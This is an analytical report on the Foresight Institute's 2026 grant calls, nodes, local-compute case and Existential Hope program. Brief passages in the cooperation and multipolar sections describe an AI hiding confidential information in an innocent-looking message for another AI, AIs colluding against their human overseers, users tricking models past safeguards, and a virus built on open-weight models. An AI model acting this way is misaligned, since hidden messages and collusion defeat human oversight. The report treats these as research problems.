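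In its 2026 *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, Foresight suggested Critch's work on boundaries as a foundation for "decentralized alignment", its term for keeping AIs safe without a central authority. Examples of boundaries include a cell's membrane, a person's body and private thoughts, and a community's rules about who may enter and what outsiders may do. Agents with very different goals could agree to respect such boundaries without agreeing on what is good. Each would then have a protected position to fall back on if negotiations failed. For example, two companies' AI agents might bargain hard over a price but never enter each other's computers. In this approach, a boundary is a Schelling point, an option that parties tend to settle on without communicating, such as a river as the border between two countries.

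The approach requires much less of AIs than learning everyone's values does. But some boundaries are unclear. A chatbot that persuades people to hand over their savings has not broken into anything, but most people would think it had done wrong. Competition can also ruin someone without crossing any obvious boundary. Researchers would have to define boundaries precisely enough for software to follow and broadly enough to cover manipulation. Foresight invited proposals to formalize and test boundaries.

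Foresight also asked for evidence on when human control of AI adds value. A hospital could test this by comparing the accuracy of an AI's diagnoses with and without a doctor's review, and by inserting known mistakes and counting how many the doctor catches. If doctors approve nearly everything, the review does little to protect patients, and the hospital should redesign or drop it. But such tests cannot establish which decisions people have a right to make for themselves.

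The call's proposal on AI insurance responds partly to the US government's sudden restriction of two AI models in 2026. Foresight chose insurance, an existing institution, because it thinks there is too little time to invent new ones. But insurance works badly for the largest disasters because an insurer can't pay out more than it has. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $5 million a year from the accident and $100 million from the disaster. An insurer with $1 billion can pay only a thousandth of the cost of the disaster, so its expected loss from the disaster is just $100,000 a year. It would charge about $5.1 million a year, plus expenses and profit, to cover a company whose expected damage is $105 million. If the company spent $10 million on a measure that removed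 the risk of disaster, its premium would fall by only about $100,000.

Liability for near-misses could correct this. If one disaster happens for every 10,000 near-misses, charging $100 million per near-miss would cover the expected cost, and an insurer could pay that. If only 100 near-misses happen for each disaster, the charge would have to be $10 billion, which is again more than the insurer has. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near-misses, so the scheme needs outside investigators. Foresight cites work on liability by the economist Robin Hanson and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, but says nobody has really put AI insurance into practice. It hopes smaller accidents will come before any complete loss of control. If they don't, insurers will have little to learn from. Foresight plans smaller grants for insurance and human control than for its other topics.

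### Procaccia's work on common ground

Procaccia works on social choice, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which Procaccia co-wrote, studies how an AI should choose a statement that a divided group can accept. The paper credits Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI.

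An existing system, the Habermas machine, turns people's opinions into possible group statements and picks one by voting. Chooi and colleagues object that its voting rule favors majorities. If a language model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and a statement insulting a minority 1% of the time, the rule can choose the insult when slightly more than half the group prefers it.

The proposed rule gives every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The smaller the group, the more alternatives its members must prefer. In the example above, a minority of 2% could block the insult, because its members prefer 99% of the alternatives and a group that size needs more than 98%.

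A language model can produce an almost endless number of statements, so nobody can rank them all. Chooi and colleagues designed a method that samples statements and asks sampled voters which they like least. With high probability, it finds a statement that no group can block by more than a small margin, ε. The number of questions grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four times as many. They proved no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The number of questions does not grow with the population, which is useful for a method meant for whole societies.

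They tested this on opinions that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. Their method reliably found statements with small margins, while some standard voting rules chose statements that sizable groups would have blocked. Language models asked to write common-ground statements also did well, but much worse when poorly matched to the population. Real people may be less consistent than simulated ones. The strength of a group's veto depends on which statements the model tends to write, so whoever chooses the model has some control over the result.

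Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also with Procaccia and also crediting Foresight, dealt with AIs whose decisions affect many people, such as a system that allocates kidneys. Developers often train models on pooled human ratings, which can give minority groups too little weight. The paper represents each person's preferences as a list of weights and each model's effects as a matching list called its impact. A person's benefit is then

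benefit = (weight 1 × impact 1) + (weight 2 × impact 2) + ...

Someone who gives weight 2 to a patient's age and 1 to waiting time would get a benefit of 0.7 from a model with impacts of 0.3 and 0.1. Because this formula is linear, finding the model with the greatest total benefit becomes a standard optimization problem. Developers can add conditions, such as a limit on how much any group may lose, and see how much these reduce everyone else's benefit. The method assumes that a weighted sum can describe people's preferences, though developers can add features to make the description richer.

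Wojtowicz and colleagues also looked for methods that give nobody a reason to lie. If a system adds up how strongly people care, they can gain by exaggerating. One alternative decides each question by a vote that counts only which option a person prefers. Another picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, and the researchers showed that a single model can reproduce the average result. The drawback of both methods is that they ignore how much people care.

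This research departs somewhat from *Gaming the Future*, which warns against thinking that software can add up everyone's preferences and produce an AI that gives people what they want. Foresight's 2026 call presents boundaries as an alternative to adding up preferences. Procaccia's veto rule is still close to the book in spirit, because it protects people from the outcomes they most dislike. Foresight was one of several supporters. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Procaccia $233,264 for "Policy Aggregation", and the Laude Institute has since given his team a seed grant for an online platform for political discussion, according to Harvard SEAS's *Using AI to Banish the Echo Chamber*.

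### Other cooperation grants

Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford, another grantee, studies security problems that come from interactions between AIs. Each system may pass its own tests while the group behaves dangerously, for example because members collude or because a fault spreads from one to the next. *Gaming the Future* describes an experiment in which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that one AI could hide confidential information in an innocent-looking message and that another could recover it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Schroeder de Witt's review of the field, includes a useful classification of possible threats, most of which still need solutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation supported this work before Foresight did, by paying for Schroeder de Witt's research post at Oxford.

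The Foresight Institute has also paid for tests of whether AIs collude through hidden messages, manipulate each other under supervision, or exploit others in negotiations. Other projects include safety benchmarks inspired by biology and a computer model for testing policies in a world with many powerful actors. Chandler Smith, an engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation, received a grant for multi-agent work, according to the foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Foresight's list of grantees includes Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University in St. Louis and Nora Ammann of PIBBSS, a research organization, but does not describe their projects.

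One grant supported the web application behind Intelligence Rising, a workshop in which officials, executives and researchers play out the development of advanced AI. The game's organizers, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, reported in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) that players often used cyberattacks and espionage and found cooperation difficult. Games also tended to end with several winners instead of one. This result fits Foresight's interest in multipolar futures, but it is weak evidence about what real governments would do, because players respond to rules the designers wrote. The workshops are probably more useful as practice for the people who attend.

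Foresight entered this field early, and much larger funders have followed. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* announced a joint program with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Google DeepMind. The program's priorities include realistic test environments, the behavior of large networks of agents, and ways to monitor agents after release (Google DeepMind, 2026). Another small grant for collusion tests now adds less than it would have in 2023. Work on boundaries and insurance may be a better use of Foresight's money, since it is less central to that program.

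### Research automation and forecasting

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 essay by Duettmann, makes a fuller case for this area than Foresight's announcement did. She argues that specialized research AIs could keep a single general AI from becoming indispensable. One system might predict the results of brain experiments, another might answer questions about biology papers, and human scientists would combine their work. Drexler has proposed a similar future, in which many narrow AI services can together do almost anything, including develop new services, though none of them is a general-purpose agent.

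Duettmann argues that people can influence the future more easily if they can see where it is heading. A good forecast of an AI capability might give others time to prepare a defense. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, already combine the knowledge of many participants. But skilled forecasters have limited time and can't keep thousands of predictions up to date. AI forecasters could, and she suggests they might also improve their predictions by discussing them with each other.

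Foresight's grantees in this area include Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs competitions for AI forecasters, and Adam Binksmith of AI Digest, a project of the nonprofit Sage that explains AI progress to the public. Foresight has named both without describing what they did with the money, so these grants are hard to judge. Forecasting competitions are sensible to support because anyone can check the predictions. If an AI gives an event a 90% chance and the event happens, a common scoring rule assigns a penalty of 0.01, the square of the 0.1 by which the forecast missed. A 50% forecast would get a penalty of 0.25. After a few hundred questions, it becomes clear which forecasters are better. But this requires questions that can be answered soon, and a good record on events a month away is limited evidence that an AI can predict the arrival of AGI or a disaster that has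 never happened.

Even specialized research tools could speed up AI development. Duettmann expects them to be safer than general agents, but she also hopes that people will quickly copy them to other fields, and AI could be one of those fields. An open-source agent that reads papers and designs experiments in biology needs only modest changes to do the same for machine learning, and Foresight cannot control who makes them. Duettmann grants that research AIs may become more like agents over time, but she thinks this might not matter if people build them into a system of checks and balances early. Safety would then depend on those checks rather than on the tools being narrow.

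A better defense is that AI companies have far more money and strong reasons to automate their own research, so a $100,000 grant will hardly change when AGI arrives, but it could still help a safety researcher who lacks tools for automating research. This argument supports tools for work that safety researchers need and AI companies neglect, such as checking proofs about secure software, more than it supports general research assistants. Forecasting is less likely to speed up AI directly, although a prediction that a rival is about to succeed could make a race worse.

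### Could a world of many AIs stay safe?

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann argues that there is too little research on the dangers of a unipolar future, such as permanent control by people with bad values and a single point of failure that everyone wants to attack. She also lists several dangers of a multipolar future.

The most immediate problem is racing, in which competing companies may cut corners even if all of them would prefer to be careful. The payoffs are like those in the data-sharing example, so an enforceable agreement could help. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes AI mediators and confidential monitoring that could make such agreements easier. Companies could show that they were following the rules without revealing trade secrets. Forethought warns that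 the same tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup, and it wants developers to choose carefully which versions to build. The unipolar alternative doesn't avoid racing either, because rivals would compete to be the one in charge.

AIs that are supposed to check each other might also cooperate against people. Systems with similar training may share the same faults, and then a hundred of them provide little more protection than one. A reader of Duettmann's essay suggested using AIs of unrelated designs, which are less likely to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes placing monitoring and penalties outside the agents, so that safety does not depend on what they privately intend, and tests such rules in simulated markets where competing AI sellers could collude. The approach is promising, but a market simulation has clear measures of harm, and real overseers may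 not recognize a new kind of collusion. Someone must also run the monitoring system, and a system powerful enough to punish every AI starts to resemble the central authority that Foresight wants to avoid.

A harder problem is that many people could gain the power to cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With ten such groups, it is about 1%. Duettmann replies that people can build better defenses and watch each other, using cryptography to protect privacy, without giving one government total surveillance. She admits that such systems are hard to envision. They would have to work extremely well, because in this example even cutting each group's risk by 90% would leave a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe each year. A single authority might reduce the number of dangerous groups,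 but if it became tyrannical, there might be nobody left to stop it.

People could also lose influence without any attack or catastrophe. The book's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one to have more time for surgery. But the principle does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for 10 cents, no employer has a reason to pay that person more. Cheap AI labor would also lower many prices, but land and energy would still be limited.

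People might then live on what they own, perhaps including shares in AI companies, or use technology to improve their own abilities. The authors want both people and AIs to have rights that others respect, and they expect AIs to see that taking anyone's property would set a dangerous precedent. But AIs could respect one another's property without respecting people's. People have long treated animals similarly, which the authors blame on the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. They think people, unlike animals, have a chance to set the rules before AIs become more capable, but those rules would have to last after people lost the power to enforce them.

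## What happens at its nodes and workshops?

Foresight opened its nodes, shared offices in San Francisco and Berlin, on April 1, 2026. Members get a free desk, regular talks and workshops, and, if their project qualifies, computing power for AI. Later that year, Foresight added a partner node in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI.

Foresight also wants people to run AI on hardware that they or their community own, because anyone who rents it can lose access. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The withdrawal is a good argument for models that people can download, but a weaker one for owning the hardware.

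### The three nodes

The Foresight Institute expects each grantee to attend a workshop in Berlin or San Francisco and pays for the trip. Applicants who want computing power explain how much they need and why. Foresight then gives eligible projects a computing budget or, especially when privacy is a concern, time on local machines. The program's named funders are Protocol Labs and two investment firms, Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital.

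The Berlin node is in CIC Berlin, a shared office building. Its manager, Bradley Royes, thinks people working side by side notice what their neighbors are stuck on, which rarely happens on a video call. In *Today is a big day for Foresight*, Royes says Berlin suits the program partly because universal healthcare makes it less frightening to join a risky project, and because people building tools to govern AI can meet EU policymakers. The node shares a door with Æthos, a nonprofit hub for startups working on responsible AI.

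In its first two months, the Berlin node hosted a weekly workday with a shared lunch and Safe AI Germany's first in-person event. A resident also organized a 12-hour workshop there on building AI research agents. Royes describes a lunch with two visiting researchers that led to talk of bringing a device for measuring brain activity to a July workshop. The node exists to produce such chance meetings, though a lunch conversation is still far from a research result.

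The San Francisco node's launch drew 267 people, according to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*. The institute has since held evening talks there with Robin Hanson, Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind and Ozzie Gooen of QURI, a forecasting research group.

The first "xNode", Foresight's name for a community node outside its two offices, is in Cape Town. Foresight hopes for a worldwide network of independent nodes that share computing power and people. It offers suitable teams technical advice and a little seed money. Its program page names the Cape Town partner but does not describe the node's space, equipment or members.

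The same page lists the program's first six grantees, Jeremy Leitz, Sagar Khavnekar, Richard Csaky, Patricia Craja, Julian Fleck and Jasmine Li, without describing their projects. Royes mentions another Berlin grantee, Aurélien Nicolas, the technical chief of the company Inversed. *Foresight's AI Salon* describes his project, Threshold, as a way to give AI agents identities that others can verify cryptographically. A hospital, for example, could check whose agent was requesting a patient's records before answering.

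Foresight provided desks sooner than computers, and it was still building its computing setup when the San Francisco node launched. In *Systems Administrator & Compute Support*, a job advertisement with a March 2026 deadline, it sought a part-time contractor to maintain the setup. Foresight told visitors to a Berlin open house that private hardware was "coming online soon". The program now offers access to private clusters, but its page does not state their size, which determines what models members can run.

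### The case for local compute

In its 2026 call, the Foresight Institute warns that when researchers rent computing power, the owner could expose their data, raise the price or give the capacity to someone else, perhaps because a government wants it. Foresight expects AI to become so useful that people without access will have little say in what happens. It therefore wants individuals to buy their own hardware while they can still afford it.

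Higher prices are plausible. *The Epoch Brief*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in June 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But a shortage would also raise the price of the chips people would need for their own cluster.

Downloaded models also have a scientific advantage because they stay the same until their users change them. Styler, a linguist at UC San Diego, points out that researchers who use a company's model over the internet can't confirm that it is the same model they used yesterday, so they can't run properly controlled experiments. This matters for AI safety because nobody can repeat a test of whether a model deceives people if the company has since changed the model.

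To support its case, Foresight says that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. This matches Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI added up the companies' AI chips, converting each type into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. It cautions that its data do not cover every owner and that the conversion does not fully reflect how chips perform in practice. Epoch AI's newsletter put the same companies' share at about two-thirds, so the 71% figure is approximate.

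The figure also measures who owns the chips, not who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from these companies. The five owners have a lot of power, but a small research group needs very little capacity and can switch between owners as long as they compete for customers. The figure is better evidence that a few companies could shape AI's future than that a researcher in Berlin will soon have nowhere to run a model.

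### What the June 2026 withdrawal showed

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government was reportedly worried that people could bypass the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks.

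Anyone running an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, could have kept working. This includes teams on rented servers, since the government restricted models and not chips. A team with an open-weight model ready as a backup could have switched to it the same day. No local cluster could have run the withdrawn models, because Anthropic does not release their weights.

Owning the hardware would matter more if governments restricted renting. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) describes the Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to American technology, which could affect the Berlin and Cape Town nodes. However, it is aimed at people who rent American chips because they aren't allowed to buy them, and they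 couldn't legally build a cluster with those chips either. Local hardware would mainly protect people who bought it before the rules changed.

Governments could also restrict open-weight models. Idah's *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* reports that in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to do so prematurely. A ban would not delete existing copies, but they would become outdated.

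A cyberattack in 2026 may be a better example for Foresight. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* recounts how Hugging Face, which hosts open models, responded to an accidental attack from OpenAI. Closed models failed to defend the company, so it turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2. The newsletter's team had a similar experience when the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged a request to scan software for security problems. Defenders who have their own copy of a capable model don't have to get their requests past a company's filter.

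### How good are the models that people can download?

Foresight's plan depends on open-weight models staying close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In June, Epoch AI had estimated an overall gap of four months. For cybersecurity, which Foresight especially cares about, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months.

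In most research, being three months behind is a small sacrifice for independence. A team testing a new way for AIs to negotiate rarely needs the latest model. The delay matters more to a team defending a network against attackers who have a better model. The plan also relies on a few companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to give away models that cost a great deal to train, and owning a cluster wouldn't protect researchers if those companies stopped.

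### What a local cluster costs

According to *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (Tangermann, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive thinks it makes no sense for people to run their own models at home. Altman has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI sells access to its models, but the cost of a good home system is a problem.

*Building a personal, private AI computer on a budget* describes a machine that cost about €1,700. That total includes €660 for two graphics cards and €569 for a workstation the builder already owned. Running the machine at 500 watts for eight hours a day would add about €440 a year in electricity, at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour.

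The cards together have 48 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model they can run. A common way to shrink a model is to store each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, so that a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes and fits comfortably. But the full GLM 5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to Cyrus, a company whose blog covers hardware for open models. It would take up about 377 gigabytes, nearly eight times what the machine has. A household with a €1,700 computer is therefore much more than three months behind the best closed models.

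Adding more cheap computers doesn't easily solve this. Geerling (2025), in *I regret building this $3000 Pi AI cluster*, connected ten tiny computers with 160 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half of what GLM 5.2 needs at 4 bits per weight. Computers that share a model also have to keep sending each other data, which slows them down.

Cyrus priced Nvidia's DGX Station, a desktop machine for large models, at about $100,000, the usual maximum for one of Foresight's grants. The station has 252 gigabytes of its fastest memory, so GLM 5.2 would need heavier compression or would have to use slower memory as well. Willison noted in 2025 that a server with eight H100 chips rented for around $24 an hour. That server has considerably more fast memory than the station, and $100,000 would rent it for about 4,170 hours. That is two years of use at 40 hours a week, or less than six months of continuous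 use.

Owning is therefore much more attractive for a group that keeps its machines busy. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* estimates that renting the 810,100 chip-hours its researchers had used in the year so far would have cost $2.7 million, or about $3.30 per chip-hour. The university cautions that this estimate is rough and uses public list prices, and it does not subtract the cost of buying and running the cluster. A shared cluster at a node could have the same advantage, since one member can use it while another is asleep or writing.

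Foresight suggests that home users could sell their idle capacity through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. The income might make a cluster affordable, but the owner would be handling strangers' requests on a machine bought partly for privacy. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) instead argues that open models need publicly funded computing power and institutions, because few organizations can afford to run them well. Public clusters would be cheaper per person than private ones, though their users would again depend on a government.

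### Does this help attackers?

Both defenders and attackers of a network can download open-weight models. Users can remove the models' safeguards, and on private hardware nobody else sees what they ask the models to do. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes an alarming prototype virus, built by researchers from the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, that uses open-weight models to break into computers. It then runs the models on the victims' graphics chips to work out how to infect more machines. Thousands of home clusters owned by non-experts would be ideal targets, so the secure cluster management that Foresight requests is essential to the plan.

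Foresight concedes that open models and open compute "can be dangerous in some ways" but says centralization has its own risks. It has become somewhat more explicit about the danger. In June 2026 it warned only about concentrated power on its program page, but in the autumn version it also warned about AI with "civilization-destroying capabilities".

David Siegel, of the investment firm Two Sigma, gives a fuller version of the same reply in a Fortune essay (2026). He accepts that releasing a model differs from publishing a paper, because a paper only describes a capability. But he argues that a published scientific result can also help the wrong people, and that societies respond with monitoring and rules instead of making physics secret. He adds that closed models leak too, and that users trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

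This argument is persuasive for today's models, but it overlooks the fact that nobody can recall an open model. If a company discovers that its closed model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can fix or withdraw the model that afternoon. An open model's permanence protects researchers from arbitrary government orders, but it also prevents justified orders from working. Whether that protection is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the best open models become, and Foresight does not say how dangerous they would have to be for it to stop supporting their use.

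The objection applies less strongly to Foresight's own grants. Foresight is asking for easier ways to run models that others have already released, and criminals can rent or steal computing power without its help. A home cluster is also far too small to train an advanced model. The harm would come mainly if these methods were adopted so widely that governments could no longer learn much about dangerous uses of AI by asking a few cloud companies.

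### Workshops, Vision Weekends and the fellowship

Foresight's technical workshops bring together specialists to start projects. The largest so far at the new nodes was probably the July 18–19, 2026 workshop in Berlin on security and user-controlled AI. Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* describes about 80 selected participants, including grantees, cryptographers and funders, who heard short talks and then formed working groups. Participants could stay at the node for a few weeks to continue their work.

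Participants paid to attend, though they could ask for help with the cost. Foresight told American donors that benefits accounted for 20% of the ticket price and that the rest was tax-deductible. Participants voted on a $10,000 prize for the best project, but Foresight does not name the winner on the workshop page. All the projects could compete for further Foresight funding. Foresight has posted recordings of eight talks, including one by Pascal Berrang on zero-knowledge proofs that an AI meets safety requirements and one by Evan Harris on AI-driven attacks on open-source software.

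Vision Weekends are broader conferences for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. The Foresight Institute planned three for its fortieth anniversary in 2026, in Puerto Rico, London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Speakers at the December 2025 conference included Ed Boyden, a Foresight grantee, and Viren Jain, who works on brain mapping at Google. The conference also included a $10,000 contest for project proposals. A more expensive All Access Pass added a laboratory tour and parties with speakers and sponsors. In 2024 Foresight warned in its newsletter that all tickets would double in price three weeks before the event. Vision Weekends probably account for most of Foresight's conference income.

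Foresight also runs a fellowship, whose members attend its events and appear in its newsletter. In November 2025 Foresight reported that Guanyu Lu had published a paper on detecting hydrogen leaks with infrared light, and that Dean Thomas had won a place in an accelerator run by Renaissance Philanthropy. Thomas wants chemists to submit experiments as digital designs that automated laboratories carry out. Foresight also reported that a former fellow, Stephane Redon, had made the molecular design program SAMSON free for noncommercial use.

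These are real achievements, but the newsletter contains no claim that the fellowship caused them. The effects of Foresight's events are similarly hard to determine, because only a few finished projects, such as the report on brain emulation, have a visible connection to a workshop. People who meet at a conference may start a company two years later without telling the organizers, so the events' effect could be larger than the public record suggests. It could also be close to zero if the same people would have met anyway.

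### Nanotechnology and longevity

In the nodes program's call for nanotechnology projects, the Foresight Institute argues that researchers in separate fields are developing the parts of a molecular machine. Some design new proteins, others fold DNA into chosen shapes, and others move atoms with the tip of a microscope. Few work on combining these methods. Foresight thinks projects that combine them cross too many disciplines for universities and are too early for investors. It wants AI tools that design and simulate working nanomachines, demonstrations of single assembly steps, and plans for defending against misuse.

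Royes wrote that the Foresight Institute had funded several future Nobel laureates "decades before their acclaim". Foresight lists two winners of its Feynman Prize who later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. David Baker won the two prizes 20 years apart, in 2004 and 2024, but J. Fraser Stoddart won them only nine years apart, in 2007 and 2016. Choosing both showed good judgment, although the Feynman Prize rewards work already done rather than funding it.

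The longevity call is based on the idea that advanced AI may eventually make aging much easier to treat, so Foresight wants to help people alive today survive until then. One approach is to replace old tissue with young tissue, which doesn't require understanding everything that goes wrong as tissue ages. Another is reversible biostasis, which would give medicine time to improve. Foresight also wants data that would let outsiders check genetic predictions and measures of aging.

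Since the nodes offer desks and computers, someone who designs a protein there will need a partner with a laboratory to make it.

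## What is Existential Hope, and what has the program done?

Existential Hope is Foresight's program on what good long-term futures could look like and how people might reach them. It grew out of a website that Duettmann had started by 2018, and it now includes a podcast, a newsletter, an online course, prizes, a fellowship and two detailed scenarios for the future of AI. Foresight has published audience figures for the program, but apparently no measurement of whether it changes what people do.

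### What the term means

The term comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), in which two Oxford researchers tried to define existential catastrophe. Bostrom had defined an existential risk as a threat of early extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The paper considers a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance that people will ever escape. This is the kind of event people should try to prevent. But if they did escape, the loss would not have been permanent, so the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

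"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" bases its definitions on the future's expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding the results. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of this expected value, and an existential eucatastrophe is an event that makes it much higher. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

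Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and humanity has a 50% chance of each. The expected value is 0.5 × 100, or 50. If scientists then invent a cheap defense against engineered pandemics that raises the chance of the good future to 90%, the expected value rises to 90. The invention could count as a eucatastrophe even though it only removed a danger and made the good future itself no better. An invention that left the odds at 50% but made the good future worth 180 would also raise the expected value to 90.

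Under the same scheme, if the regime cut the chance of a good future from 50% to 4%, the expected value would fall from 50 to 4, which is an existential catastrophe. Losing the remaining 4% would be another. If people instead overthrew the regime and restored the old odds, the rise from 4 back to 50 would be a eucatastrophe.

An event that was certain to happen can't be a eucatastrophe, because its benefits were already part of the expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe, but they count the rise of intelligence as one only to the extent that it wasn't inevitable.

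Existential hope therefore overlaps substantially with reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this, but they argue that people think more naturally about events than about things that fail to happen. The definition is also open to debate. Greaves (2023) suggests in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, on the best understanding of "potential", losing potential is the same as losing expected value. If so, the choice between the two definitions matters less than the regime example suggests.

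Foresight uses the term "eucatastrophe" much more loosely than Cotton-Barratt does. Beatrice Erkers and Vilhelm Skoglund (2023) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the program's website gave cryopreservation and safe fusion energy as examples of possible eucatastrophes. Cotton-Barratt has said that even successful whole brain emulation might not qualify, because its effect on the long-term future is unclear. His doubt is awkward for Foresight, which funds brain emulation partly in the hope that it will make the future safer.

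A bigger difference is that Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat existential hope as a probability, while Foresight Institute's *What if the future could actually be good?*, an introduction to the program's newsletter, treats it as a belief that people can build a flourishing future. Either can change without the other. A podcast, for example, could make thousands of listeners more hopeful without improving the odds. The program depends on the idea that making people more hopeful will eventually improve the odds.

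### From a website to a program

According to Moore (2018), Duettmann's site, ExistentialHope.com, had 24 topic pages in August 2018. Each was a Google document with reading lists and suggestions for action, and anyone could comment on it. The topics ranged from life extension to effective altruism. One page collected writing on meaninglessness by Nietzsche, Sartre and others, along with works that argue against despair. Duettmann wanted people to move from fatalism to "intelligent optimism", and thought this would take practical tools as well as philosophy.

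In the Future of Life Institute's December 2018 podcast *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, Duettmann said the project was in its infancy and relied on volunteers. It then seems to have stalled. In a January 2022 forum post, *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope*, Erkers called the site "long dormant", said a team was redesigning it, and asked readers for ideas. The Future of Life Institute made its $1 million grant for Existential Hope the same year.

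On February 27, 2023, Foresight held an Existential Hope Day in San Francisco, with speakers including Toby Ord, Robin Hanson and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Participants wrote six short scenarios, which Duettmann and Erkers (2023), in *Existential Hope Day 2023*, published with summaries of the talks:

| Scenario | What the future is like |
| --- | --- |
| Epistemic Revolution | AI helps people learn much faster and resolve conflicts, and everyone has privacy and access to education |
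| Multigenerational Habitat in Space | People live on Earth and in spaceships with fish ponds, and have cheap, abundant energy |
| AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing | AI coaches show people where their choices conflict with their values |
| Good Singularity | Technology advances at the best possible rate, with a universal basic income and a "true truth system" |
| Flying Cows | Unlimited clean energy powers flying electric bicycles, and decentralized networks protect privacy |
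| Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia | AGI and clean energy provide plenty for everyone, and AI mediates between communities |

These are pleasant places, but the scenarios contain few clues about how to get there. "Flying Cows" names climate change and corporate control of AI as massive challenges but doesn't explain how people overcame them. "Good Singularity" has AI that stays in line with human values, which is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. It does offer some signs of progress that people could check after ten years, including fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress. A one-day workshop could hardly produce finished plans, and the program asks for more detail in its later work.

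The largest teaching project is a free online course that Foresight made with the Future of Life Institute. It dates from February 2025 and takes about 90 minutes. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* explains that students learn worldbuilding and backcasting, then design a scenario for 2035. Worldbuilding, which comes from fiction and games, means imagining a whole society in enough detail that its parts fit together. Backcasting starts from the desired future and works backward. A student who wants cheap medical care everywhere in 2035 might decide that hospitals must be using AI diagnosis by 2032, and that regulators must therefore agree on how to test it by 2029.

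Guest lecturers include Helen Toner on who gets to decide AI's future and the economist Anton Korinek on jobs. In 2026 the program added a $10,000 competition for students' imagined worlds. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* lists the judging criteria as imagination, coherence, hopefulness, and ambition close enough to the present that someone could trace a path to it. One of the prizes was for the best institution, which is a clear improvement on the 2023 scenarios because entrants have to think about who runs their world.

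The program also offered $10,000 for a hopeful meme, meaning a short idea or image that spreads easily. Its podcast became a separate show in June 2025. Recent guests include the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Audrey Tang, who discussed how citizens dealt with AI deepfakes. According to the program's page, Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*, it supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs as fellows each year.

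### The two AI Pathways

The program's most substantial publication is AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios from August 2025 by Linda Petrini and Erkers. They interviewed experts and revised the reports after several rounds of comments. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes both as plausible futures for 2035, "not predictions or endorsements". Petrini and Erkers chose them because people often mention them but seldom work them out in detail.

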